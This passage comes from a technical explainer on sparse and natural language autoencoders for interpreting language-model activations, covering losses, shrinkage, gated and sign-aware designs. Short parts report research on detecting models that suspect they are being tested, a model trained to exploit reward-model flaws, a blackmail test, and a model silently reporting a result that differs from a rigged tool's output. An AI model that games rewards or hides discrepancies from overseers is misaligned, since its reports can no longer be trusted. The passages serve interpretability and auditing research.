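| Tennis | (1, −0.75) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| Code | (−0.8, −0.6) | −6.4 − 0.5 = −6.9 | 0 | (−0.8, −0.6) | nothing |

The last column adds up to (4.2, 3.6), and restoring b_dec gives x̂ = (5.2, 5.6), which is close to (6, 6).

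The French latent's encoder row differs from its decoder column because the encoder row determines which texts the latent fires on and how strongly, while the decoder column determines what it adds to the reconstruction. For example, an English text about tennis with magnitude 5 is (5, 0) after subtracting b_dec. Its dot product with the French direction is 3, the false alarm from the earlier example, but its dot product with the French encoder row is 0, so the latent does not fire. If we replaced the encoder row with (0.6, 0.8), the latent would fire on this text at 2.5 and add a multiple of the French direction to the reconstruction.

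Training adjusts the weights over a large collection of activation vectors to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. The penalty matters because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same vector in many ways. For example, 5 units of tennis rebuild the English tennis text's vector perfectly, but so do 6.4 of tennis plus 3 of French plus 4 of code. The first combination has a penalty of 5λ and the second 13.4λ, so training favours the first.

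Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. They penalise the size of the activations instead. They also fix every decoder column at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could halve all its activations and double its decoder columns, which would reduce the penalty without making the SAE any sparser.

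In the toy example, the squared error is 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.8 and the activations sum to 6, so with λ = 1 the loss is 6.8. Setting b_enc to zero would give the correct magnitudes and a perfect reconstruction, but raise the loss to 7. Because of the penalty, underestimating the magnitudes gives a lower loss. This effect is called shrinkage, and the gated encoders of Rajamanoharan and colleagues reduce it.

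Two numbers commonly summarise a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active per input. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when researchers replace its activations with the SAE's reconstructions. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and replacing every activation with zeros scores 0%. For example, if the model's prediction loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.2 with the reconstructions and reaches 10 with zeros, the SAE recovers 1 − 0.2/7, or about 97%. Because zeros harm prediction so much, even a flawed reconstruction can score highly. Neither number measures whether any latent matches a concept a person would recognise.

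### Giving latents names

A trained latent is just a number in a list, so naming it requires looking at the text on which it fires. With thousands of latents, researchers usually give this job to a language model. The procedure in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) is typical:

1. Run 10 million tokens through the model and record where each latent fires.
2. Show a language model 40 passages on which the latent fires, drawn from all ten deciles of activation strength, and ask it to describe what they have in common.
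3. Give a language model the description and 100 new passages, 50 that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't, and ask it which are which.

The last step tests the description. If "text in French" is a good description, someone who has never seen the latent's activations should be able to use it to predict where the latent fires.

A simpler approach is to describe a latent from only its strongest examples, but this can mislead, as it did for neurons. *Binary Sparse Coding* shows a latent whose strongest activations are all in computer code, while its weaker ones are in many kinds of text. The latent belongs to a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input. Suppose such a latent fires on 10,000 tokens, and only the strongest 1,000 are in code. Anyone who read the top 20 examples would name it "code". That name would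 fit all 50 test examples if they were also chosen from the strongest activations, but only 5 if they were drawn evenly from all ten deciles. Since only 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens are in code, the latent would have a precision of 10% as a code detector.

A latent with activation 20 adds twenty times as much to the reconstruction as the same latent with activation 1, so a name based on its strongest activations may describe most of what it contributes. But anyone who counts every activation above zero as a detection needs a name that also covers the weak ones. Otherwise, they can raise the threshold and accept lower recall.

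Random passages are also easy negatives, as they were for neurons. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter test, which adds as many as 50 passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction is active. Descriptions are written from one set of articles and tested on another, and two language models each test the descriptions the other wrote. Even then, a balanced test gives little information about precision on rare concepts, and the scores need to be compared with a random baseline.

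### Do latents separate concepts better?

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents distinguish concepts more cleanly than a model's own coordinates do. They used Google's Gemma-2-2B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and SAEs that other groups had published. The concepts came from five labelled datasets covering parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and types of encyclopedia article.

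One way to measure overlap between concepts is to pick the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and count how many are shared. For parts of speech, all four classes shared about 38% of these units in Gemma and about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 latents. A shared unit can still distinguish concepts by how strongly it activates. For example, if a latent is usually near 10 on sports news and near 50 on business news, its value helps tell the two apart.

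The group's separability score takes this into account. For each unit, they estimate the distribution of its activations under each of k concepts. They compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average of these distributions minus the average of their entropies. Dividing by log₂ k and taking the square root gives a number between 0, when the distributions are identical, and 1, when they don't overlap. A layer's score is the mean over its units.

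For example, suppose a unit is "high" on 90% of sports articles and 10% of business articles, and "low" on the rest. The average of the two distributions is half high and half low, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each separate distribution has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The divergence is the difference, 0.531 bits, and the score is 0.73. A unit that is high on 60% of sports articles and 40% of business articles scores only 0.17.

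| | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no SAE | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16,000 latents, L0 = 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 = 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 = 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek, no SAE | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
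| DeepSeek SAE | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

Every SAE beat its own model on every dataset. The Gemma SAE that is both wider and sparser scored best, and sparsity seems to account for much of its lead, since the equally wide SAE with an L0 of 197 did worse than the narrow one on three of the five datasets. More sparsity doesn't always help, though. In an earlier preprint under the same title, which used partly different datasets, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) found that cutting L0 from 116 to 55 lowered separability on SST-2 by 18%.

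These results don't settle the dispute over neurons, because the study uses "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream, and MLP neurons would have been a harder comparison. The scoring also gives a unit the maximum of 1 whenever all its activations come from a single concept. A latent that fired on only one sports article would get a perfect score but be useless as a detector of sports, so the scoring may favour sparse units.

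The group's second experiment is less vulnerable to that problem. They tried to erase one concept without reducing the model's accuracy on the others, by weakening each activation according to how likely it was to have come from the target concept. In Gemma, this method was more selective in the SAEs than in the original coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the group set the relevant units to zero instead, the SAEs were more selective in only 19 of 40. In the DeepSeek model, the SAE again made erasure more selective in most cases, but perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose by 7.1 when the target was a part of speech, compared with 0.27 without the SAE.

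### Describing an activation in words

An SAE can only detect concepts that are in its dictionary, and someone still has to interpret each latent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, consists of two language models. A *verbalizer* receives an activation vector in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of it. A *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, which stays frozen.

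Untrained copies produce nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads about half a page of text at a time and guesses which features a language model would use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Reinforcement learning then repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of activation vectors, scaled to length 1.
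2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of each vector.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild the vector from each description.
4. Update the verbalizer to make descriptions with a low squared error more likely, and update the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its starting style. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures success, with 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average vector. FVE is about 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and 0.6–0.8 for the finished NLAs. The scaling in step 1 removes the vector's overall length, so an NLA never receives it.

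Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to answer questions with known answers, such as what kind of text the model was reading. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On the classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A language model given only the original text would do well on all these tests, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing NLAs.

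An NLA can also be used to look for something the text doesn't reveal, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Nobody can check the answer directly, so the group changed conditions that should affect it. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. The NLA flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the models never voiced suspicion. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Steering the model's activations towards "this is a test" raised the rate, and steering away lowered it. These results are good evidence that the measurement tracks something real, but the percentages are not calibrated, since sampling 100 tokens would have raised them.

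### When the descriptions are false

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. In one example from Anthropic's general-audience summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description of a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot included the false claim that the prompt contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme are right more often than claims about names or details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims are right 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for repeated themes and checking anything important by other methods.

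They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They had some reason to expect a drop, because deleting a true claim hurts reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. When Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) later repeated the training on three smaller, open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released, the source text did not support 76–93% of claims. That measure is harsh, since a correct statement about what the model plans to write next could also count as unsupported. Yet the same descriptions let a reader pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

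Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that descriptions can be both useful and unreliable because training only requires them to *identify* the activation. If the verbalizer always writes the wrong king's name for texts about a certain dynasty, the reconstructor can learn what that name stands for, and the verbalizer is rewarded despite the false claim.

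Zhang and Turner tested this with Qwen2.5-7B by asking Claude to write false warm-start guesses. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. For the normal NLA, 7.6% of claims were plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. The FVE stayed high partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly. An NLA warm-started on only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, still reached 0.67. Training did remove text that didn't help reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every guess, it disappeared within 100 training steps.

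This result comes from one small model and a small dataset, but it shows that a high FVE can't establish that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which barely affected reconstruction. This suggests that the descriptions don't rely on secret codes in their wording, but it doesn't show that they are true, because a paraphrase of a false claim is still false and carries the same information.

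Changing the reward may reduce unsupported claims. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. The reconstructor's best single guess therefore doesn't improve, and the description gets no reward. Lek and colleagues instead give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up, and "horizontal" helps with that task. For Gemma-3-12B, this reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, while the descriptions remained about as useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims with a set of extensions, and found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

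### Sentences or a fixed list?

The main advantage of an NLA is that it can express concepts for which an SAE has no latent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the reward models used to train chatbots, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to discover why the model behaved this way. Neither the NLA nor the SAE had been trained on the documents that taught the model about these flaws. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the flaws themselves, whereas the NLA's descriptions sometimes named the flaws. According to Anthropic's summary, agents with NLAs succeeded 12–15% of the time, while agents without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

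A fixed list of latents has large advantages for routine detection. An SAE gives every latent a value on every token, so a researcher can set a threshold and measure precision and recall. An NLA writes a different description each time, and a concept may be active without being mentioned. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, suspicion appeared less often in the NLA's descriptions than in Claude's own output, and descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion omitted it. The NLA's verbalizer may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain, which is much harder for an SAE because its encoder is only a linear step and a ReLU.

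An NLA also generates around 500 tokens for each activation it describes, which takes too much computation to monitor every token of a long transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs to produce hypotheses and other tools to test them. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then traced the computation through sparse latents and found one for "ends in 91" already active while the model was processing the question.

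## Why separate whether a concept is present from how strong it is?

In a basic SAE, a latent's activation represents both whether the latent is active and how strongly. The L1 penalty helps determine whether it is active but causes shrinkage in its estimated strength. Several designs calculate the two separately, and the gated SAE of 2024 is the main one for language models.

### Shrinkage in a single latent

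Take an SAE with one latent, and an input on which the feature's true magnitude is a. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is

(a − f)² + λf, with f ≥ 0.

The slope of this loss with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, that value would be negative, and the lowest loss allowed is at f = 0. So the best activation is

f = max(0, a − λ/2).

With λ = 1, this gives:

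| True magnitude | Activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | all of it |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5% |

The quantity λ/2 is both the detection cut-off and the amount subtracted from every magnitude above it. Setting λ = 1 makes the latent ignore interference of up to 0.5, but it also makes every nonzero estimate 0.5 too low. Reducing λ to 0.2 cuts the bias to 0.1, but the latent will then fire on any interference above 0.1. The bias also distorts the ratios between magnitudes. In the table, 10 is ten times as strong as 1, but its activation is 19 times as large.

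When an SAE has several latents with perpendicular directions, each activation is also too low by λ/2. The amount changes when the directions overlap. For the French text about tennis in the earlier toy SAE, the activations that minimise the loss at λ = 1 are each about 0.31 too low.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same constant loss, then looked for it by training SAEs with 2,048 latents on the residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M. In every layer except the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original vectors.

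The derivation also implies that how often a feature occurs doesn't affect how much it is suppressed, but Wright and Sharkey's measurements contradict this. They estimated each latent's suppression by retraining the SAE without the penalty and recording how much the latent's contribution grew. Contributions grew by a larger factor for weakly activating latents, as expected, but also for frequent ones, and the correlation between this factor and log frequency was 0.79. The formula for one latent therefore explains only part of the suppression in a real SAE.

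### Why not rescale afterwards?

Multiplying every activation by the same number doesn't correct them all. In the table, doubling turns 0.5 into the correct 1, but it also turns 9.5 into 19, when the correct value is 10. Adding 0.5 to every active latent corrects all the magnitudes that the latent detected, but it leaves the true magnitude of 0.3 at zero. Adding 0.5 to inactive latents too would make every latent active.

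Wright and Sharkey tried the multiplying version. They kept the encoder fixed, gave each latent its own scaling factor, and trained these factors without the penalty (in one variant, they also trained a new constant offset). Scaling alone reduced the squared error by 6% and closed 16% of the gap in perplexity between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. Retraining the decoder as well brought these figures to 9% and 24%. They could not retrain the encoder this way because far more latents fired on each token without the penalty.

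So most of the error remained. Some of it may come from directions the SAE learned badly because of the penalty. For example, if French and tennis have separate latents, rebuilding the French text about tennis, with magnitudes 5 and 2, incurs a penalty of 7λ. With a single latent pointing along their sum, (5, 4), the penalty would be only 6.4λ. If the two concepts often appeared together in these proportions, the penalty would push the SAE towards learning the combined latent, and rescaling it afterwards could not separate the two concepts.

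### Choosing first, estimating second

Statisticians faced this problem long before SAEs. The Lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") is a linear regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. It selects variables by setting the other coefficients to zero, and it also shrinks the remaining coefficients.

One remedy is to use the Lasso only to select variables, then refit them by ordinary least squares, with no penalty. Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010), in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, proved that the refitted estimates converge at least as fast as the Lasso's and have a smaller bias. This can hold even when the Lasso misses some of the right variables. When it selects exactly the right ones, the estimates are the same as if those variables had been known in advance. ConSDL, a method for decomposing activation vectors, likewise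 refits the magnitudes after choosing which concepts are active.

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns against tuning λ for the Lasso alone and then reusing it with refitting, which tends to work badly. A λ tuned for the Lasso has to be small enough to limit shrinkage, so it will probably select too many variables. Refitting removes the shrinkage, so λ can be larger.

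Spike-and-slab models make the same separation using probabilities. Each unit's value is the product of a "spike", which is 0 or 1, and a "slab", which is a real number. The spike and slab are z and c in the notation used earlier for the linear representation hypothesis. *Bayesian and L1 Approaches to Sparse Unsupervised Learning* (2011) points out that such a model can set a unit to exactly zero and acts much like a penalty on the number of active units.

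Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, used a spike-and-slab model to learn features from images. They objected that an L1 penalty ties how rarely units are active to how small their values are when active, and saw little reason for the two to go together. In their model, unit i is active with probability σ(bᵢ), where σ is the logistic function. If the unit is active, its value follows a normal distribution with its own mean μᵢ and its own spread. Lowering bᵢ therefore makes the unit active less often without changing μᵢ. The drawback is that the probabilities of units being active on a given input can't be computed exactly, so the method approximates them through repeated updates (20, for instance), while an SAE's encoder needs only one pass.

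Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features*, found a one-pass version. They had noticed that the biases of autoencoders tend to become large negative numbers during training. A negative bias is useful for selection, because it keeps a unit at zero unless the input matches the unit's weights well. But the bias is still there when the unit is active, so with a bias of −1, a match of 5 becomes an activation of 4. They replaced the activation with a product of a selection function and a linear encoding:

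activation = h(w·x) × (w·x), where h is 1 if w·x > θ and 0 otherwise.

With θ = 1, a match of 5 now gives 5, and a match of 0.8 gives 0. Konda and colleagues trained these autoencoders on reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty, and in most experiments fixed θ at 1 for every unit. They removed the threshold at test time because they wanted good inputs for an image classifier, not a list of active features. A detector needs that list and a good threshold for each latent.

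### How the gated SAE works

Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the gated SAE in April 2024. It learns a threshold for each latent and restricts the penalty to the part of the encoder that determines which latents are active. For one latent, let

u = w_gate·(x − b_dec)

be the match between the input and the latent's encoder weights. The encoder uses u in two paths:

- The gate path computes π = u + b_gate. The gate is 1 if π is above zero and 0 otherwise.
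- The magnitude path computes m = ReLU(exp(r_mag) × u + b_mag).

The latent's activation f is the gate multiplied by m. The number r_mag sets the scale of the magnitude path, and taking its exponential keeps the scale positive.

Giving the magnitude path its own weight vector instead of reusing u would have made the SAE about 50% larger. With shared weights, each latent needs only two more numbers than in a basic SAE: r_mag and a second bias.

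The gate is hard to train because it is a step function. Increasing b_gate very slightly almost never switches the gate from 0 to 1, so the gradient is zero, and training gets no information about whether b_gate should be higher or lower. Applying the L1 penalty to the gate's output would therefore have no effect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the values of π from before the step instead, in a loss with three terms:

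loss = ‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ Σ ReLU(πᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The main reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂(f)‖², trains the decoder and the magnitude path. No penalty acts on f, so training doesn't push the magnitudes to be too small.

The sparsity penalty, λ Σ ReLU(πᵢ), pushes positive values of π down towards zero, where the gates close, and on its own it would close every gate.

The auxiliary reconstruction error trains the gates to open when they should. It measures how well the decoder rebuilds x when ReLU(π) is used as the list of activations, so a gate that is wrongly closed makes the error larger. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder and cannot change the decoder's weights. Otherwise, the shrunken values in ReLU(π) would distort the decoder too. Running the decoder twice increases the computation per training step by up to 50%.

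The sparsity and auxiliary terms together are the loss of a basic SAE with a fixed decoder. In the one-latent example, ReLU(π) is therefore max(0, a − λ/2), as before. At λ = 1, a true magnitude of 1 gives π = 0.5, which opens the gate. The magnitude path can then return 1, which removes the bias. A true magnitude of 0.3 leaves the gate closed, so the gated SAE misses the same weak feature as the basic SAE.

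### One encoder with a jump

Because both paths use u, we can rewrite them as a single encoder. The gate opens when u > −b_gate. Multiplying both sides by exp(r_mag) and adding b_mag gives

exp(r_mag) × u + b_mag > b_mag − exp(r_mag) × b_gate.

The left side is the magnitude path's value before its ReLU. Call it v, and call the right side θ:

θ = b_mag − exp(r_mag) × b_gate

The latent's activation is then v if v is above θ, and 0 otherwise. (If θ is negative, the ReLU still removes negative values.) For example, let exp(r_mag) = 2, b_gate = −3 and b_mag = −1, so that θ = −1 + 6 = 5. An input with u = 4 has π = 1, which opens the gate, and v = 7, which is above 5. An input with u = 2.5 has π = −0.5, which leaves the gate closed, and v = 4, which is below 5. The activation jumps from 0 to 5 at the threshold, so it is never between them.

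Konda and colleagues' activation is the special case where the scale is 1, b_mag is 0 and θ is fixed. JumpReLU SAEs, a later design, use the same form but train θ directly.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a toy case in which the jump helps. A feature is present on half of all inputs. When it is absent, interference from other features makes u vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, u varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 1 catches about 98% of true cases and fires on about 16% of the rest. But an ordinary ReLU also measures the magnitude from its threshold, so even doubling the result can't make it right everywhere:

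| u | ReLU from 0 | ReLU from 1, doubled | Jump at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The ReLU that starts at 0 gives the right magnitudes but fires on half of the inputs where the feature is absent. The jump function also gives the right magnitudes, and it keeps the higher threshold.

### What the 2024 experiments found

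Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and basic SAEs on three language models: the one-layer GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B. They trained the SAEs on MLP neuron activations in GELU-1L, and on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream at five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma. Gated SAEs take more compute to train, so they gave the basic ones 50% more latents to compensate, usually 196,608 rather than 131,072. They then varied λ and plotted loss recovered against L0.

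At every site in Pythia, the gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss at a given L0. The same was true in Gemma at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites. At many sites, they needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. These pairs from their results show the pattern:

| Site | Type | L0 | Loss recovered | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 20 | Basic | 27.8 | 97.2% | 0.88 |
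| | Gated | 12.3 | 97.1% | 1.00 |
| Pythia-2.8B, attention, layer 4 | Basic | 62.1 | 91.0% | 0.93 |
| | Gated | 24.7 | 90.9% | 1.01 |
| Pythia-2.8B, MLP, layer 12 | Basic | 16.2 | 71.9% | 0.88 |
| | Gated | 8.2 | 72.1% | 1.00 |

The last column measures shrinkage as γ, the single number that minimizes the squared error when every reconstruction is divided by it. A γ below 1 means the reconstructions are too small. γ equals the average of ‖x̂‖² divided by the average of x̂·x. In the one-latent example, a true magnitude of 1 became 0.5, so γ is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

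γ is a fairer measure of shrinkage than the ratio of lengths that Wright and Sharkey used. Suppose an SAE rebuilds (3, 4) as (3, 0) because it has no latent for the second coordinate. The reconstruction is 60% as long as the original, but γ is 9/9 = 1 because the first coordinate hasn't shrunk. γ was close to 1 for the gated SAEs, but lower for the basic ones, where it generally fell further as λ increased.

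The halving of L0 is less clear-cut. A basic SAE has no threshold to suppress tiny activations, and each of them adds as much to L0 as a large one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning these activations with little compute might close some of the gap. Some of the basic SAEs on Gemma also trained badly. In the residual stream at layer 27, at most about 3% of their latents fired at all, compared with around 30% for the gated SAEs. The comparison there probably reflects training problems as much as shrinkage.

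To check that the latents were still interpretable, five people rated 150 latents from Pythia and seven rated 192 from Gemma. They mostly did not know which kind of SAE or which site a latent came from. They scored each one 2 if they could explain it, 1 for maybe and 0 for no. The gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. That is good evidence that gating doesn't make latents much harder to interpret, and weak evidence that it makes them easier. The raters concentrated on the strongest activations, though, so we can learn little from the study about the weak ones, which a threshold affects most.

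The group also changed parts of the method one at a time on GELU-1L. The results got worse when they let the auxiliary term change the decoder, and slightly worse when they removed r_mag or gave the two paths completely separate weights.

In their most informative test, they froze a basic SAE's directions and rescaled its latents, learning a new scale and offset for each one's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated SAE. They concluded that most of the gated SAE's benefit comes from learning better directions. However, the test left the basic SAE's many weak activations in place, which could account for some of the remaining gap.

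In another test, they discarded the encoders and used a search algorithm to rebuild each vector from the decoder directions alone. The best gated dictionary was then only slightly better than the best basic one. Together, these results suggest that the gated SAE's main advantage comes from its encoder.

### How separate are the two paths?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues say the gated SAE separates detection from estimation. With shared weights, however, the separation amounts to a threshold and a scale for each latent. The gate and the magnitude both depend on the input only through u, so two inputs with the same u get the same gate value and the same magnitude.

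This matters when directions overlap. If the encoder weights for French equal the French direction, the gate cannot remove the earlier false alarm on English text about tennis without also missing French text with the same u. Separating the two requires different encoder weights, which a basic SAE can also learn.

For the same reason, adding a gate to a latent without changing its weights cannot improve how well u ranks the inputs. In the toy case, the ReLU from 1 and the jump at 1 fire on the same inputs, so both have a 16% false-alarm rate. The jump improves only the magnitudes. If a gated latent detects a concept better than a basic one does, the reason must be a better threshold or a better direction found in training.

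Sharing weights also means that the sparsity penalty still affects the magnitude path, because the penalty helps shape w_gate and the magnitude path uses the same direction. Separate weights did no better, which suggests that this does little harm, at least to reconstruction in a one-layer model. The experiment did not measure whether separate weights would help detect particular concepts.

It is also unclear what the magnitudes represent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that most features are yes-or-no properties, such as whether a text is about basketball, and that the magnitude represents the model's confidence that the property is present. If so, an accurate magnitude is useful for detection as well.

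### Letting a latent go negative

Both basic and gated SAEs allow only positive activations. If a model represents "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" with opposite directions, the SAE needs two latents. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) lets one latent represent both, with a positive activation for one and a negative activation for the other. Cammarata similarly counted a neuron's two poles separately.

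The encoder computes t = d·(x − b_dec), where d is the latent's decoder direction, and a gate value π = αt + β. The gate has a threshold on each side:

- If π is above δ₊, the activation is ReLU(g₊t + b_mag).
- If π is below −δ₋, the activation is −ReLU(−g₋t + b_mag).
- Between the two thresholds, the activation is zero.

When both thresholds, both scales and α are 1 and the offsets are 0, t = 3 gives 3, t = −4 gives −4 and t = 0.5 gives 0. The loss has the same three parts as the gated SAE's, but the penalty applies to how far π goes beyond either threshold. Wieciech and colleagues found the auxiliary term essential. Without it, 98% of latents were dead, meaning they never fired, and only about two fired per token.

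The first test used artificial data with known magnitudes, in which 128 signed features shared 512 dimensions. The sign-aware SAE's magnitudes had to be multiplied by about 1.04 on the positive side and 1.06 on the negative side to match the true values. For an SAE that also allowed negative values but used an ordinary L1 penalty, the factors were 1.24 and 1.26. Comparing against true magnitudes gives more direct evidence against shrinkage than γ does. An ordinary gated SAE needed twice as many latents to match the sign-aware SAE's accuracy.

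On real activations, the group compared sign-aware SAEs with 16,384 latents to gated SAEs with 32,768. They used MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream from a middle layer of Pythia-1B and of SmolLM3-3B. With an average of 64 active latents, the sign-aware SAEs were about as accurate as the gated ones despite having half as many latents. The difference in R² (the share of variance that the reconstruction explains) ranged from −0.008 to +0.022 across the six sites. The sign-aware SAEs also had a smaller share of dead latents at every site, by 35 to 82 percentage points. On Pythia's MLP outputs, the share was almost zero, compared with 74% for the gated SAE.

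The dead latents may be partly due to the version of the gated SAE used for comparison, which had to use its decoder direction as its encoder direction. The 2024 version learned the two separately, and in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' experiments on the MLP outputs of Pythia-2.8B, more than 94% of gated latents were alive. The sign-aware design also had problems when trained with 32,768 latents on SmolLM3's residual stream. Training repeatedly became unstable once the thresholds began to change, and some reconstructions were far worse than guessing the average vector. Resetting the thresholds of dead latents during training prevented this.

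### When unrelated concepts share a latent

A latent that can be positive or negative works perfectly for two features with exactly opposite directions, but the loss doesn't require features to be opposites. Suppose two features are equally common and equally strong, never occur together, and have directions with cosine c ≤ 0. Wieciech and colleagues show that a single latent representing both loses at least a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. This fraction is zero for opposite directions (c = −1) and one half for perpendicular ones (c = 0).

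For example, suppose the features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best shared direction is (0.71, −0.71), which gives the first feature a positive activation and the second a negative one. At magnitude 1, the first feature gives t = 0.71, and the latent reconstructs it as (0.5, −0.5). The squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, half of the original squared length.

The trained SAEs often had this drawback, even though it seems serious. Wieciech and colleagues took 150 latents that fired in both directions and showed two language models the passages from each side, without labels. In the cases where the models agreed, they labelled the two sides as clearly opposed in only 1.5% and as unrelated in 64%, compared with 0% and 65% for randomly paired sides. One of the few clear opposites had concrete, countable plural nouns on one side and abstract ones on the other. The models agreed with each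 other only moderately, and when both sets of passages came from the same side of a latent, they recognised a connection just 75% of the time. Even so, the results are so close to those for random pairs that probably few of the latents are meaningful opposites.

Pairs of gated latents with nearly opposite decoder directions did no better, with 63% judged unrelated. So opposite directions in activation space often don't correspond to opposite meanings.

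Positive and negative values of a latent had opposite effects on the model's output. The group set a latent to a strongly positive value, then a strongly negative one, and recorded how the probabilities of possible next tokens changed. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite changes, the sign-aware latents averaged 0.83. Random directions scored below zero because moving the activations either way harmed the predictions similarly.

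For detection, each sign of a latent's activation needs its own name and test of precision and recall. If the positive side of a latent fires on French text and the negative side on tennis, a detector that only checks whether the activation is nonzero will confuse the two.

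## Where is the line between active and inactive drawn?

An SAE's encoder computes a number, called the pre-activation, for every latent on every token, and a rule then determines which latents count as active. In a basic SAE, a latent is active if its pre-activation is above zero, while a gated SAE learns a threshold for each latent. Three other rules have since become common, and they can mark different latents as active on the same token.

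### Four decision rules

- **ReLU** keeps every pre-activation above zero.
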